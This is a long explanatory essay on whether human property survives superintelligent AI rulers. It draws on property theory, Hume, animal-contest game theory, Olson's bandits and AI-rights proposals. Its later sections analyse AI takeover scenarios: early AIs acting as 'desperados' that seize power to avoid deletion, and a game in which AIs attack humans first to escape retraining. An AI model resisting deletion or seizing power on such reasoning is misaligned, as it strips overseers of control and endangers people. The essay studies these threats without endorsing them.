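# Would human property rights survive under superintelligent rulers?

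## What it means for property rights to survive a change of rulers

Property is the set of rules a society uses to settle who controls which things. Human governments make those rules today, and human police and courts enforce them. Some researchers expect AI systems to become far more capable than any person and think they could gain the powers governments now hold. If that happened, would people keep what they own?

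Property rights here cover houses, savings, company shares, the human body, and claims to resources in space that nobody has reached. The question is hard to answer with a plain yes or no because ownership consists of several rights, and a new ruler could leave some of them alone while taking the rest.

### What an owner has

Lawyers tend to divide ownership into separate rights and burdens, though everyday speech treats it as all or nothing. In his 1961 essay "Ownership", the legal scholar A. M. Honoré listed eleven "standard incidents" that normally come with owning a thing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property*, an owner may possess the thing, use it, manage it (decide who else uses it, and how), take the income from it, consume or destroy it, and pass it to someone else. The entitlement has no expiry date. The owner also has a right to security, by which Honoré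 meant that others have no power to take the ownership away. The remaining incidents are that an owner must not use the thing harmfully, can lose it to creditors, and gets the full rights back when a lesser right such as a lease runs out.

Four rights from that list matter most for AI: to use a thing, to keep others off it, to transfer it, and to be safe from anyone taking it. Owners often have some of these rights without others. *Property and Ownership* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a building in a historic district, whose owner may run it as a shop or a hotel but may not replace it with a skyscraper. Some philosophers prefer to treat ownership as a single relation between a person and a thing rather than a "bundle" of rights. Many who accept the bundle view still regard the right to exclude as the most important right in it. The bundle view is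 useful for thinking about a change of rulers because it allows some property rights to survive without others. A ruler might let people live in their houses but forbid them to sell, or keep paying dividends while taking over every company's decisions.

Safety from taking is different in kind from the other three. Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist whose 1913 article opens *An Introduction to the Modern Philosophy of Property*, distinguished a claim from an immunity. A claim puts another person under a duty, such as a neighbour's duty to stay off the lawn. An immunity means that another person has no legal power to change the owner's position. A neighbour who parks on the lawn breaks a duty but can't transfer ownership by parking there. A sheriff with a court order to sell the lawn for debt can transfer ownership, so the owner has no immunity against that sheriff.

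How secure property is depends on who might take it. Most owners today have strong immunity against their neighbours but much weaker immunity against the state. The US Constitution, for instance, lets the government take private property for public use as long as it pays compensation. Expropriation means taking property without either the owner's consent or full payment. A road authority that forces the sale of a house expropriates the owner if it pays a tenth of the price, but not if it pays the full price.

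### Title and control

Legal title is a claim that the rules in force recognise. Effective control is the ability to use a thing and keep others from using it. A burglar has control of a stolen necklace but no title to it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, workers occupy a steel factory to stop its owner, Jennifer, from closing it. Jennifer still has title, but she has lost control. She calls the police, who evict the workers at public expense, so she regains control without relying on her own strength.

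Much of the argument about AI is about how a new ruler would respond to that phone call. Title is valuable to weak owners because somebody strong enforces it, and a change of rulers changes who that is. The new ruler might send the police as before. It might repeal the rules, which would end Jennifer's title along with her control. Or it might keep the property register accurate but never send anyone, leaving her with title to a factory she cannot enter. A title that nobody will enforce eventually stops being a title, because the rules behind it are no longer in force, but there is no sharp line for when this happens.

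Control can also last for generations without ownership. Under feudal systems, serfs, lords and kings all had some attachment to the same land, but according to the encyclopedia it is doubtful that any of them had a property right in it.

### One ruler or many

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of superintelligence as a mind that far outdoes the cleverest people in almost every field, including science, general wisdom and social skill. A superintelligent AI ruler would therefore be far more capable than any human in nearly every kind of thinking and planning. Social skill matters for property rights because a system that could out-argue any lawyer might acquire property by contract as easily as by force.

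Much depends on how many such systems there are and whether they can restrain each other. A single ruler is one system, or a set of copies with one shared aim, that no other agent can check. The literature also calls this a "singleton", a term from Bostrom (2005). *What is a Singleton?* uses the term more broadly, for any world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which could include a democratic world republic. Bostrom's singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. In Hohfeld's terms, an AI of this sort could remove any immunity held by the people living under it.

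A singleton wouldn't necessarily take people's property. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that one might do little more than guarantee security while a huge variety of independent agents pursued their own ends. But no outsider could punish a singleton for breaking its own rules, so what happened to property would depend on what the singleton wanted.

The other case is a society of many AIs with separate aims and unequal strength, in which even the strongest must take the others into account. Humans would be its weakest members. If AIs that began with different aims learned to coordinate perfectly, they would effectively become a single ruler.

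Which case comes about depends partly on how long takeoff lasts, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first system through may have no equal. If it lasts years or decades, rivals have time to catch up, and AIs develop within an economy that already has courts and contracts. The writer Guive Assadi, who favours giving AIs property of their own, discusses the odds using a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. Its key quantity, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Doubling all the effort so far makes software four times as efficient if *r* is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if *r* is 0.5. When *r* is above 1, AIs that improve AI software set off an accelerating loop, called a "software intelligence explosion". When it is below 1, the loop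 dies out.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi calls the available estimates of *r* extremely noisy. He thinks *r* is about as likely as not to have been above 1 in recent AI history, but he gives the explosion itself only a 5 to 10% chance, because the supply of chips would be fixed while it ran and the AIs would have to generate all their own data. Lowering the probability for these reasons is reasonable, but the size of the reduction is his personal judgement and isn't calculated in the essay.

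A single ruler could still emerge after a slow takeoff. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form, and some of the routes he described are gradual. For example, advanced cultures might converge on the same values, or public support for a world authority might grow after a catastrophe.

### One owner and four possessions

Suppose a retired teacher in Kansas City owns her body, a house, shares in an index fund (which holds stock in every large company), and a claim to a distant galaxy. She traded some of her fund shares for the claim.

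Her body is the oddest item. Defenders of self-ownership hold that each person has the same rights over their own body that an owner has over a thing. But she cannot sell her body outright or lose it to creditors, so it fails one common test of property, which is that it can be transferred to someone else. She does control it about as completely as anyone can control anything, at least until something stronger seizes her.

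Even the teacher's house, which seems the simplest case, depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a parcel of land generally lies in some state's territory, has mostly artificial boundaries, and needs infrastructure, if only a road to reach it. A ruler could let the teacher keep her house and still strand her there by closing the road.

The fund consists almost entirely of legal title. On a strict view that limits property to things people can touch, company shares don't count as property. She has never controlled the factories and data centres behind her shares. She has an entry in a register and a stream of dividends, and both last as long as other parties honour them.

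The teacher does not yet have legal title to the galaxy. Andromeda, the nearest large one, is about 2.5 million light years away and lies outside any state's territory. For her to own it, some future authority would have to recognise her claim, and machines would have to travel there and act on her behalf over a span several times longer than the human species has existed.

For each of these things, one can ask whether she keeps her title, whether she keeps control, and whether what remains is enough to live on. Writers often conflate these questions, but the answers can differ. Even if she keeps both title and control, she may not have enough to live on. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, considers a world in which machines can do all the work. The share of income that goes to the machines' owners then rises towards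 100%. The teacher would be a rentier, someone who lives on returns from property instead of wages, and she would do well out of her fund because its dividends would grow. Her house would help her much less, because an ordinary house provides shelter but plays no part in making computers, robots or energy.

Someone with a house but no investment fund could keep everything they own and still have no income to buy food, unless taxes or charity supported them. According to Trammell and Patel, 42% of Americans held no stocks in 2022.

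People could also lose their property rights and still live, perhaps very comfortably. A ruler could abolish every property title on Earth and then feed everyone generously.

### Where the question came from

An early source of the dispute is a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that controlled molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) and could rearrange the solar system unopposed. Such an AI would neither hate people nor love them, he wrote, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He was not writing about property, but if he is right about what such an AI would do with people's bodies, their ownership of houses and shares hardly matters.

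In a short 2009 piece called "Prefer Law to Values", the economist Robin Hanson cared more that robots and humans should share a law that keeps the peace than that robots should have the right values. He compared the choice to picking a country to retire in. Other people who thought about future robots mostly wanted them to have the right values.

The question came up again on 29 December 2025, when Trammell and Patel published their essay. It is mainly about how unequal wealth would become, and it proposes a steep worldwide tax on capital as the remedy. In a note introducing the essay, Patel predicted that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would be "controlling all the galaxies". *AI and the Human Condition*, in the technology newsletter Stratechery, described the essay as widely discussed.

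Many of the replies challenged an assumption in Trammell and Patel's essay. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises, but listed the premises he thought they had left unstated, including that the universe continues to support human life, that humans remain the main holders of capital, and that private claims remain valid indefinitely and at any scale. He called a heavy wealth tax the mild case of not respecting private property. He also quoted Yudkowsky, who compared relying on human property law against a superintelligence to showing the sea a card with "I OWN YOU" written on it in crayon.

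Hanson thinks people could keep their property under far more capable machines, provided the machines settle their own disputes by the same law that protects humans. Assadi thinks that if many AIs gradually joined the existing economy, they would leave human property alone for fear of making their own less secure, though he expects no such restraint from a single AI without equals. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he added that his argument does not require AIs to have any use for human labour. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think that a superintelligence with aims of its own would have no reason to respect human property rights or spare the owners. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay criticising talk of trading shares for stars, treats property as even more fragile than human survival.

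## Owning one's own atoms: the claim and what honouring it would cost

The teacher could survive losing her house, her shares or her galaxy, but not her body. Yudkowsky's remark about atoms implies that an indifferent AI would treat that body as raw material. The natural reply is that the atoms are hers. Philosophers have defended versions of this claim for centuries, though they were concerned with human rulers and taxation.

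### The claim to own oneself

The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke derived ownership of goods from ownership of the body. In *Two Treatises of Government*, he wrote that although the earth is common to everyone, "every man has a property in his own person", and concluded that a man's labour is his too. Someone who gathers wild fruit joins his labour to something nobody owns, and the fruit becomes his.

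Locke did not give people complete ownership of themselves. His *Second Treatise of Government* denies them the liberty to destroy themselves, because they are the property of the God who made them. It also says that people shouldn't harm one another because they are "all equal and independent". A superintelligence would not be our equal, so that reason wouldn't apply to it. It also couldn't claim to own people as their maker, and if making something confers ownership, humans would own the superintelligence.

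*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) gave the idea its best-known modern form. Nozick defined a property right in a thing as the right to decide what happens to it, within limits set by other people's rights. An owner may leave his knife wherever he likes, for example, but not in someone's chest. People therefore own themselves if they have the right to decide what happens to them and what they do. Anyone who forces them to work for other purposes takes over some of those decisions and becomes their "part-owner". Nozick was arguing against redistributive taxation, but an AI that dismantled people for materials would take all of those decisions from them.

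The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen disliked Nozick's conclusions but found his starting point, self-ownership, hard to dismiss. In *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, Cohen (1986) asked his fellow leftists to imagine that eye transplants were easy and that the state ran a lottery among people with two good eyes. Each loser must give one to a blind person. Nobody deserves good eyes, and a blind person needs one eye more than a sighted person needs a second. Even so, Cohen found that people who scoffed at self-ownership lost confidence when he asked them who should decide about their eyes. He didn't regard this as proof, since one could oppose the lottery on the more modest ground that two eyes are a basic need, and that duties to strangers begin only after one's own basic needs are met.

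His main criticism was that self-ownership may be worth very little by itself, because people can do almost nothing without using some part of the outside world. If the community owned the world jointly, and each person needed the community's permission to use any of it, people would own themselves in name only. Cohen thought a worker with no property, who can't use tools or land without a capitalist's permission, is in a similar position. The teacher would be worse off than the worker under a ruler that owned the ground and the air, since she would need the ruler's permission to stand or breathe.

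Nozick had a partial answer. Locke let people take things out of the common stock only if they left "enough and as good" for others. Nozick considered a weaker version, which still forbids people to take things if that stops others from freely using what they used before, unless something makes up for the loss. That seems to rule out enclosing the air. But a footnote in the second part of Cohen's *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, and Equality* (1986) suggests that this condition might protect people very little. On Cohen's reading, Nozick thought people without property have a just grievance only if they are worse off than they would have been had the world stayed in common. People whose labour nobody wants to buy might then die without a just grievance, since they would have died in the state of nature anyway.

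Under superintelligent rulers, that could describe nearly everyone's labour. Foraging once supported perhaps ten million people, and about 8.3 billion are alive now. Most of them could not have lived off an unowned world, so they have little ground for complaint by this baseline.

### John Moore's spleen

Judges have been more reluctant than philosophers to call the body property. In 1976 surgeons at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed the spleen of John Moore, who had leukaemia. According to Moore's complaint, his physician, David Golde, had already arranged to take parts of the spleen for research and didn't tell him. For years afterwards Moore travelled from Seattle to give blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm, on the understanding that his health required it. Golde grew a cell line from Moore's white blood cells, and the university patented it. A biotechnology company gave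 Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000. Moore sued, and his claims included conversion, the legal wrong of interfering with someone's personal property.

In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California assumed that Moore's allegations were true and still rejected his property claim. He could sue Golde for hiding his research and financial interests when he asked for consent, but he could not sue anyone for taking his cells. The majority found no earlier case in which a patient had kept enough of an interest in removed cells to bring such a claim. A state statute also required that human tissue eventually be buried, burned or otherwise safely disposed of, which left patients with few of an owner's usual rights. And the judges worried that patients could claim ownership of every cell sample passed between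 laboratories, exposing innocent researchers to lawsuits. They did not hold that removed cells can never be property.

Two judges dissented on the property claim. Justice Mosk took the bundle view and argued that Moore could still own his cells even though the statute had removed some of his rights over them. Justice Broussard pointed out that the ruling would stop a patient from suing for conversion if somebody stole cells the patient had donated on conditions. He also objected that the ruling denied Moore the value of his cells but let the defendants keep it.

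The case was about tissue that had already left the body. The majority affirmed that an adult of sound mind decides whether to accept treatment, but this protection came from rules about consent, and the court saw no need to add property rights. A new ruler could therefore honour every property title in California without promising anything about bodies. The teacher would need the ruler to keep the rules on consent, assault and murder as well.

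### Why the claim can't be to particular atoms

The atoms in a body don't stay there. *The Red Blood Cell–Liver Axis*, a 2026 review, estimates that a person replaces nearly 1% of their red blood cells every day, or about 200 billion cells. Fat and muscle change more slowly. According to *Incomplete Healing as a Cause of Aging*, the body replaces about 10% of its fat cells and 6.6% of its skeletal muscle each year. Even cells that survive for decades replace the material they are made of. *Importance of Energy, Dietary Protein Sources, and Amino Acid Composition* reports that the heart typically renews its proteins every 30 days.

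Parts of the lens of the eye are exceptions. Nuclear tests after the Second World War raised the level of radioactive carbon in the air, and researchers can use the rise to date when a tissue formed. With this method, Lynnerup, Kjeldsen and colleagues (2008), in *Radiocarbon Dating of the Human Eye Lens Crystallines*, found that certain proteins in the lens keep their original carbon for life. *No turnover in lens lipids for the entire human lifespan* reports the same for the fats in the centre of the lens, based on 23 donors.

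So if the teacher owned a fixed set of atoms, only a small part of her property would still be in her body by old age. The rest would be in the sea, the soil and other people. Nozick raised a similar puzzle about Locke's theory. If someone pours a can of tomato juice into the sea and its molecules spread evenly, does he come to own the sea, or has he just lost his juice? The same question applies to the atoms people breathe out.

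A right to particular atoms would also fail to protect her, because a ruler could cut off her food without taking any of them. To be useful, the right has to cover her living body, even as the matter in it changes. It would resemble the right of a riverside landowner who is entitled to a flow of water but doesn't own the water.

### Beings as far above us as we are above animals

Whether a stronger being would have any duty to respect such a right is a separate question. Nozick approached it through the treatment of animals, in pages later excerpted as *Constraints and Animals*. He described "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", a position that allows people to sacrifice an animal whenever the total benefit exceeds the animal's loss, but never to sacrifice a person for the benefit of others. He thought this gave animals too little protection. He also noted that adding up happiness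 goes wrong if there are "utility monsters", beings that gain far more from each sacrifice than the victims lose, because it then seems to require sacrificing everyone to them.

In chapter 3 of the book, Nozick asked whether beings from another galaxy could stand to us as we are usually thought to stand to animals, and whether they could then use us for their own good. People tend to assume that nobody may sacrifice them for anyone. Nozick raised the possibility that no human may sacrifice them for another human but a higher being may sacrifice them for itself. Since people have never met a higher being, both views have the same implications in every case anyone has faced. Our confidence that killing people for their usefulness is wrong comes entirely from cases where the killer was another human, so it doesn't support one view over the other.

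Nozick imagined visitors who pass through every human stage of moral development in childhood, then fourteen more. They announce that they may sacrifice humans to preserve their own higher capacities, but they can't explain the reasoning to creatures as primitive as us. Nozick gave no verdict, though he remarked that a later stage can be a decline, since people also reach senility by passing through the earlier stages.

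Defenders of the body right often base it on rational agency, the ability to reason, choose and follow principles. Nozick doubted that any of these abilities was enough on its own. If intelligence is what protects a being from interference, he asked, would more intelligent beings be free to interfere with us? He conjectured that the ability to shape one's life by an overall plan matters more, because it lets a life have meaning. But he admitted he hadn't explained why this makes it wrong to destroy such a life.

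The strength of the teacher's claim to her own body depends largely on whether agency works as a threshold or a scale. If protection rises with agency, a superintelligence outranks her by a wide margin, and she is in roughly the position of a pig. If there is a threshold and she is above it, the ruler's greater ability gives it no extra claim on her. Ordinary morality favours a threshold, at least among humans, since it doesn't entitle a brilliant surgeon to an average person's kidney. But people have put the threshold just below themselves, and they would need a reason why there couldn't be a second one just above them. Nozick's life-planning idea helps a little, because the teacher keeps her ability to plan a life when a better planner arrives. Newborns and people with advanced dementia don't have that ability, though, so their bodies would need protection on some other ground.

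Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a version of the animal problem with Assadi. Animals in some sense understand "please don't kill me", he said, and people kill them anyway. Assadi replied that reciprocity is missing, because animals don't respect that rule themselves. The teacher is in a better position than the pig, because she can promise not to kill and keep her word. But her ability to keep a bargain doesn't show that the stronger party owes her a bargain. Nozick had already made this objection to basing rights on moral agency.

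### How little the bodies amount to

A ruler that left people's bodies alone would give up very little matter. At an average of 50 kg, children included, 8.3 billion people weigh about 4 × 10¹¹ kg. Earth weighs 6 × 10²⁴ kg, so all human bodies make up about one part in 15 trillion of the planet. Burning them, at roughly 10 megajoules per kilogram, would release as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight in about 25 seconds. Even converting their whole mass into energy, which nobody knows how to do, would match the Sun's total output for about a minute and a half.

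Assadi told AXRP that he finds the "you're made of matter" argument "a bit stupid" because most of the matter that people control is outside their bodies, so an AI that wanted materials would gain far more by taking their other property. The figures support him, since the top metre of soil on the world's farmland weighs about 150,000 times as much as all humans combined. Assadi added that humans eat pigs because pigs are unusually good food, not because humans need matter in general.

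Filan agreed about the proportions but answered that people need things outside their bodies to live. The calculation therefore has to include more than the atoms in their bodies. He also thought that early AIs would be more likely to kill people to stop them from interfering, or from building rival AIs, than to get their atoms. That motive doesn't depend on how much a body weighs.

### What a living body needs

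A human body runs on about 100 watts, or roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day, so everyone alive together uses about 8 × 10¹¹ watts. By comparison, the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷. All of the Sun's light passes through an imaginary sphere around it with a radius of 150 million km, Earth's distance from the Sun. Earth blocks a disc with a radius of 6,371 km, so its share of the light is the disc's area divided by the sphere's, or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

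However, humans have to get their energy from food, not directly from sunlight. Farms and pastures cover about 48 million square kilometres, around a third of all land, and receive about 9 × 10¹⁵ watts of sunlight. That is some ten thousand times the power that human bodies use, mainly because plants store so little of the light they receive and livestock lose most of what the plants store.

| What the ruler leaves to people | Power (watts) | Share of sunlight reaching Earth | Share of the Sun's output |
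|---|---|---|---|
| The energy their bodies run on | 8 × 10¹¹ | 1 part in 200,000 | 1 part in 500 trillion |
| The sunlight on today's farmland | 9 × 10¹⁵ | about 5% | 1 part in 40 billion |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | all of it | 1 part in 2 billion |

Better technology could greatly reduce the energy needed to feed people. A ruler that could make food from electricity at 10% efficiency would need about 8 × 10¹² watts to feed everyone, less than half the power the world economy uses today.

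Each person uses only about 0.6 kg of oxygen a day, and the atmosphere holds enough to supply everyone at that rate for more than 600,000 years, even if plants stopped making more. But people need the air to stay breathable, which means that nobody may strip it away, poison it or replace it with something that suits machines better.

Keeping the temperature bearable is probably the hardest part of honouring the claim. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts from the Sun and has to radiate the same amount back to space. Its temperature rises roughly as the fourth root of the power it radiates, so adding 1.4% to that power, from reactors or from energy beamed down from orbit, would warm the surface by about one degree, not counting the effects of any change in ice or cloud. That extra heat is about eighty times humanity's present energy use. An AI economy that doubled its energy use every year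 from humanity's present level would reach that point in under seven years. Solar panels would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that light anyway. Still, if the teacher has a right to a bearable climate, she can in effect limit everyone else's industry on the planet.

A ruler could avoid most of these sacrifices by moving people off Earth. If it gave each person 1,000 tonnes of shelter, soil, water and air, the total would be about 8 × 10¹⁵ kg, which is the mass of an asteroid some 20 km across and only about a billionth of Earth's. Everyone could stay alive, but the ruler would have taken the planet, including every house and field on it. Moving the teacher by force would violate the self-ownership that the scheme was supposed to respect. But to refuse to go, she would need a right to the place where she is standing, and self-ownership doesn't give her one. This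 is Cohen's objection again, and it matters here because a ruler needs very little to keep people alive somewhere, whereas leaving them where they are means leaving most of Earth's surface more or less as it is.

### Why the cost is highest at the start

Early on, nearly all of a superintelligent ruler's mines, factories and power stations would be on Earth, as would nearly all the matter it could reach. It would compete with people for land and for the planet's limited capacity to shed waste heat, and people's needs would take up a noticeable share of its resources. Comparisons with the Sun's whole output, which make that share look almost negligible, apply only to a ruler that can collect that output.

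That share would shrink as the ruler expanded. Energy use would have to double about 13 times from today's level to equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and another 31 times to equal the Sun's output. By then, leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up one part in two billion of that output, though a ruler with no reason to leave that sunlight might still take it.

Matter would stay scarce for longer than sunlight. Earth has only about 1/450 of the planets' combined mass, but most of the rest is in the gas giants. Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets. A ruler that wanted rock and metal for building could therefore give up a lot of material by leaving Earth alone, even if it had more sunlight than it could use.

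## Why the strong respect the property of the weak

A superintelligent ruler would give up something by leaving Earth to its human owners, so it would need a reason to do it. Among humans, the strong often leave the weak alone. A boxer doesn't take his elderly neighbour's car, and most governments don't empty their citizens' bank accounts. The boxer's restraint is easy to explain because the police are stronger than he is, but governments command the police, so their restraint is harder to explain. Philosophers, biologists and economists have offered several explanations, and nearly all of them rely on something the weaker party can do, such as fight back, produce goods or trade. The retired teacher in Kansas City lives on her dividends and couldn't hurt a superintelligence, so it is hard for any of these explanations to show why one would respect her property.

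### Hume's creatures

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume thought property rests on convention. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he compared this convention to two people rowing a boat, who keep time although neither has promised anything. In the same way, each person leaves other people's goods alone because they leave his alone, and everyone gains.

Hume asked in *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, when property would stop being useful. Nobody would bother with it if everything were as plentiful as air, or if people cared about strangers as much as themselves. Property also lapses in desperate times, as when shipwrecked sailors grab whatever will keep them afloat or the authorities open private granaries in a food shortage. Hume thought people need property only between these extremes, where goods are scarce but work can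 produce more of them, and where people are selfish but able to restrain themselves.

He then imagined rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, however badly we provoked them. He thought humanity would oblige us to treat them gently but justice would not, and they could own nothing against our will. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." If a superintelligence had the same power over us, the teacher might go on living in her house, but only with its permission. *Hume on Resentment* notes that the creatures can resent their position. They still have no part in the conventions that create rights, because those conventions form among rough equals.

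One of Hume's real examples is less comforting than the imaginary one. Europeans, he wrote, were so far ahead of the native peoples of America that they imagined themselves in the position of the stronger party in that example, and they abandoned both justice and humanity. Gentle treatment depends on the stronger party having some compassion and acting on it. In Hume's other real example, men acting together had the strength to keep women from owning anything, but women could usually break up the men's alliance and win a share of the rights. This example is more hopeful because a weak group may not need strength of its own if it can divide the strong.

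Hume also gave a reason why a very intelligent ruler might have less use for property rules than humans do. He thought that someone who knew nothing of human nature would begin by giving the most to the most virtuous. People can't run a society that way, because merit is hard to judge and everyone overrates their own, so they use fixed rules, such as letting people keep what they make and leave it to their children. But Hume allowed that an infinitely intelligent being who decided each case separately could distribute goods by merit. A superintelligence would not be infinitely intelligent. And several superintelligences with different aims would still disagree about who should get what, however well each judged, so they would want rules that a single ruler could do without.

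People already respect the property of owners who could never fight back, which is an obvious objection to Hume. A baby can inherit a house, for example. But the baby's title is safe because stronger people have reasons to defend it. The baby has relatives, who are backed by courts and by the many adults who want their own wills enforced. The teacher would need allies with similar reasons among the machines.

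### When an intruder should back off

Hume's creatures can't resist at all. A model from biology gives a way to work out how much resistance is enough.

In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) asked how animals would evolve to behave in disputes over things like territory. In a simple version, two equally strong animals want the same territory, and each can fight or back off. If an injury would harm an animal more than the territory would benefit it, the population can settle on the rule "fight if you own it, back off if you don't". The rule is stable, meaning that an animal that breaks it does worse than those that follow it. The opposite rule, under which owners give way to intruders, is also stable.

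Ownership can settle a dispute simply because everyone expects it to. Such a dispute is a coordination game, in which each party does best by following the rule it expects the others to follow. Possession is an obvious focal point, a rule that parties settle on because each expects the others to pick it. The economist Robert Sugden argued in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986) that human property could have developed this way without a government designing it.

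The teacher and a superintelligence are far from equal, so suppose the intruder wins a fight with probability *q*. It gains a prize worth 10 if it wins and loses 30 if it is defeated. Against an owner who fights, its average winnings are 10*q* and its average losses are 30(1 − *q*). It should back off when 10*q* is less than 30(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* is below 0.75.

| Intruder's chance of winning | Its average gain from fighting | Cost of losing at which it would break even |
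|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | 10 |
| 75% | 0 | 30 |
| 90% | 6 | 90 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 990 |
| 99.9% | 9.96 | 9,990 |

Respect for ownership can survive a fair amount of inequality in strength. An intruder that wins two fights out of three should still leave the owner alone. But as the intruder's chance of winning, *q*, approaches 1, the penalty for losing must grow without limit to deter it. An intruder that is certain to win will never suffer that penalty, so no finite penalty can deter it.

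Even below 0.75, the owner is less secure than the table suggests. With the same stakes, she should fight a determined intruder only if *q* is below 0.25. When *q* is between 0.25 and 0.75, it is stable for intruders to respect owners, but also for owners to give way to a determined intruder. Which rule holds depends on what each side expects, so a long history of respect helps the owner. Maynard Smith and Parker call a rule "paradoxical" if it favours the weaker contestant, and think such rules are possible but unlikely in nature. Above 0.75, history makes no difference, because the intruder gains by fighting no matter what the owner does.

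An owner is safer when the intruder places little value on the prize. The threshold for *q* equals the loss from a failed seizure divided by the sum of that loss and the value of the prize. If the teacher's house is worth only 0.01 to the ruler, and the ruler would lose 30 if a seizure failed, it should hold back unless its chance of success is above 99.97%. This is a serious argument that small holdings would be safe while AIs could still fail. It gets weaker as AIs improve, because a superintelligence would be very unlikely to lose to one pensioner, and a failure would do it less harm.

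Harm that falls on the winner is a better deterrent. If taking a prize of 10 causes the intruder 12 worth of damage and disruption even when it succeeds, it should leave the prize alone at any value of *q*. Weak owners can't do much to make a superintelligence lose, but they might be able to make winning harmful to it.

The teacher gets little protection from caring more about her home than the ruler does. *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* analyzes contests in which the two sides differ both in how much they value the prize and in how quickly fighting harms them. The side with the higher ratio of value to rate of harm should stand its ground. Suppose the house is worth 100 to the teacher and 1 to the ruler, but an hour of conflict does 10 units of harm to her and 0.001 to the ruler. Her ratio is 10 and the ruler's is 1,000,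 so she should leave. A rule that owners win may still hold when the two sides are fairly similar.

In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Grafen (1987) found a weakness in the rule of respecting ownership that has nothing to do with strength. How much an animal gives up by fighting and losing depends on what it would have had if it had kept the peace. Suppose animals can breed only on a territory, territories last a long time, and vacant ones are rare. An animal without a territory will then probably never breed if it respects ownership, so it has almost nothing to lose by fighting and should fight even when it will probably be beaten. Grafen calls this the "desperado effect", and concludes that animals will respect ownership only in disputes that don't matter much to them.

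Early AIs could be desperados of this kind. They own nothing under present law, and an AI that expected its developer to delete it would lose little if it tried to seize power and failed. Much later, humans who had lost everything might be equally desperate, but a superintelligence would have no reason to fear them.

### The settled bandit

A ruler that could win every fight might still leave owners alone if it gained more from their work than from robbing them. The economist Mancur Olson explained this by comparing rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything, because another bandit will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who settles in one place and keeps rivals out takes a regular share instead, purely out of self-interest, because he collects more when people have a reason to go on producing. Martin McGuire and Olson worked out the theory in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority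 Rule* (1996).

Suppose a village produces 100 when nobody taxes it, and output falls by 1 for each percentage point of tax. At a tax rate of *t*, the village produces 100(1 − *t*) and the bandit collects 100*t*(1 − *t*). He collects the most at 50%, when the village produces 50 and he takes 25. At 100%, the villagers stop working and he gets nothing.

The best tax rate depends on how sharply output falls as the rate rises. If output at tax rate *t* is 100(1 − *t*)^*e*, where a larger *e* means a sharper fall, the best rate is 1/(1 + *e*). That gives 50% when *e* is 1 and 80% when *e* is a quarter. When *e* is zero, people produce the same amount whatever the rate, so the best rate is 100%.

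The teacher's fund would be close to that last case. In an automated economy, the data centres and robots behind her shares would run just as well if the dividends went to the ruler. The ruler could also take the rent from her land without reducing the amount of land. It would lose nothing if the teacher starved, whereas a bandit has to leave a farmer enough to eat if there is to be a harvest next year.

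Rentiers contribute something by saving. An investor who expects to lose everything will spend her dividends instead of reinvesting them, so less capital gets built. That matters now, and it would matter early in an AI economy if humans still decided where much of the capital went. But a ruler that took the teacher's fund could reinvest the dividends itself, and would presumably choose investments better than she does.

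Olson also pointed out that a ruler who expects to fall soon will grab what he can, while a secure one has reason to care about future revenue. A superintelligence might expect to rule for a very long time, which could give it a reason to respect the property of people who would build new things if they felt safe. That reason wouldn't extend to people whose property would yield as much in the ruler's hands as in theirs.

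### Trade, and property for AIs

Trade might protect a wider group of people, because it can make them worth more as partners than as victims. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) bases its case for peace between humans and AIs on this idea. It proposes protecting humans by giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them.

They begin with present law, under which an AI is somebody's property. If an AI's goals differ somewhat from those of the company that owns it, the company has good reason to delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would back the company. An AI that foresaw this would have reason to strike first, and humans who foresaw that would have reason to strike before it did. The table gives their illustrative payoffs, with the AIs' first in each box.

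| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The same is true for humans, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

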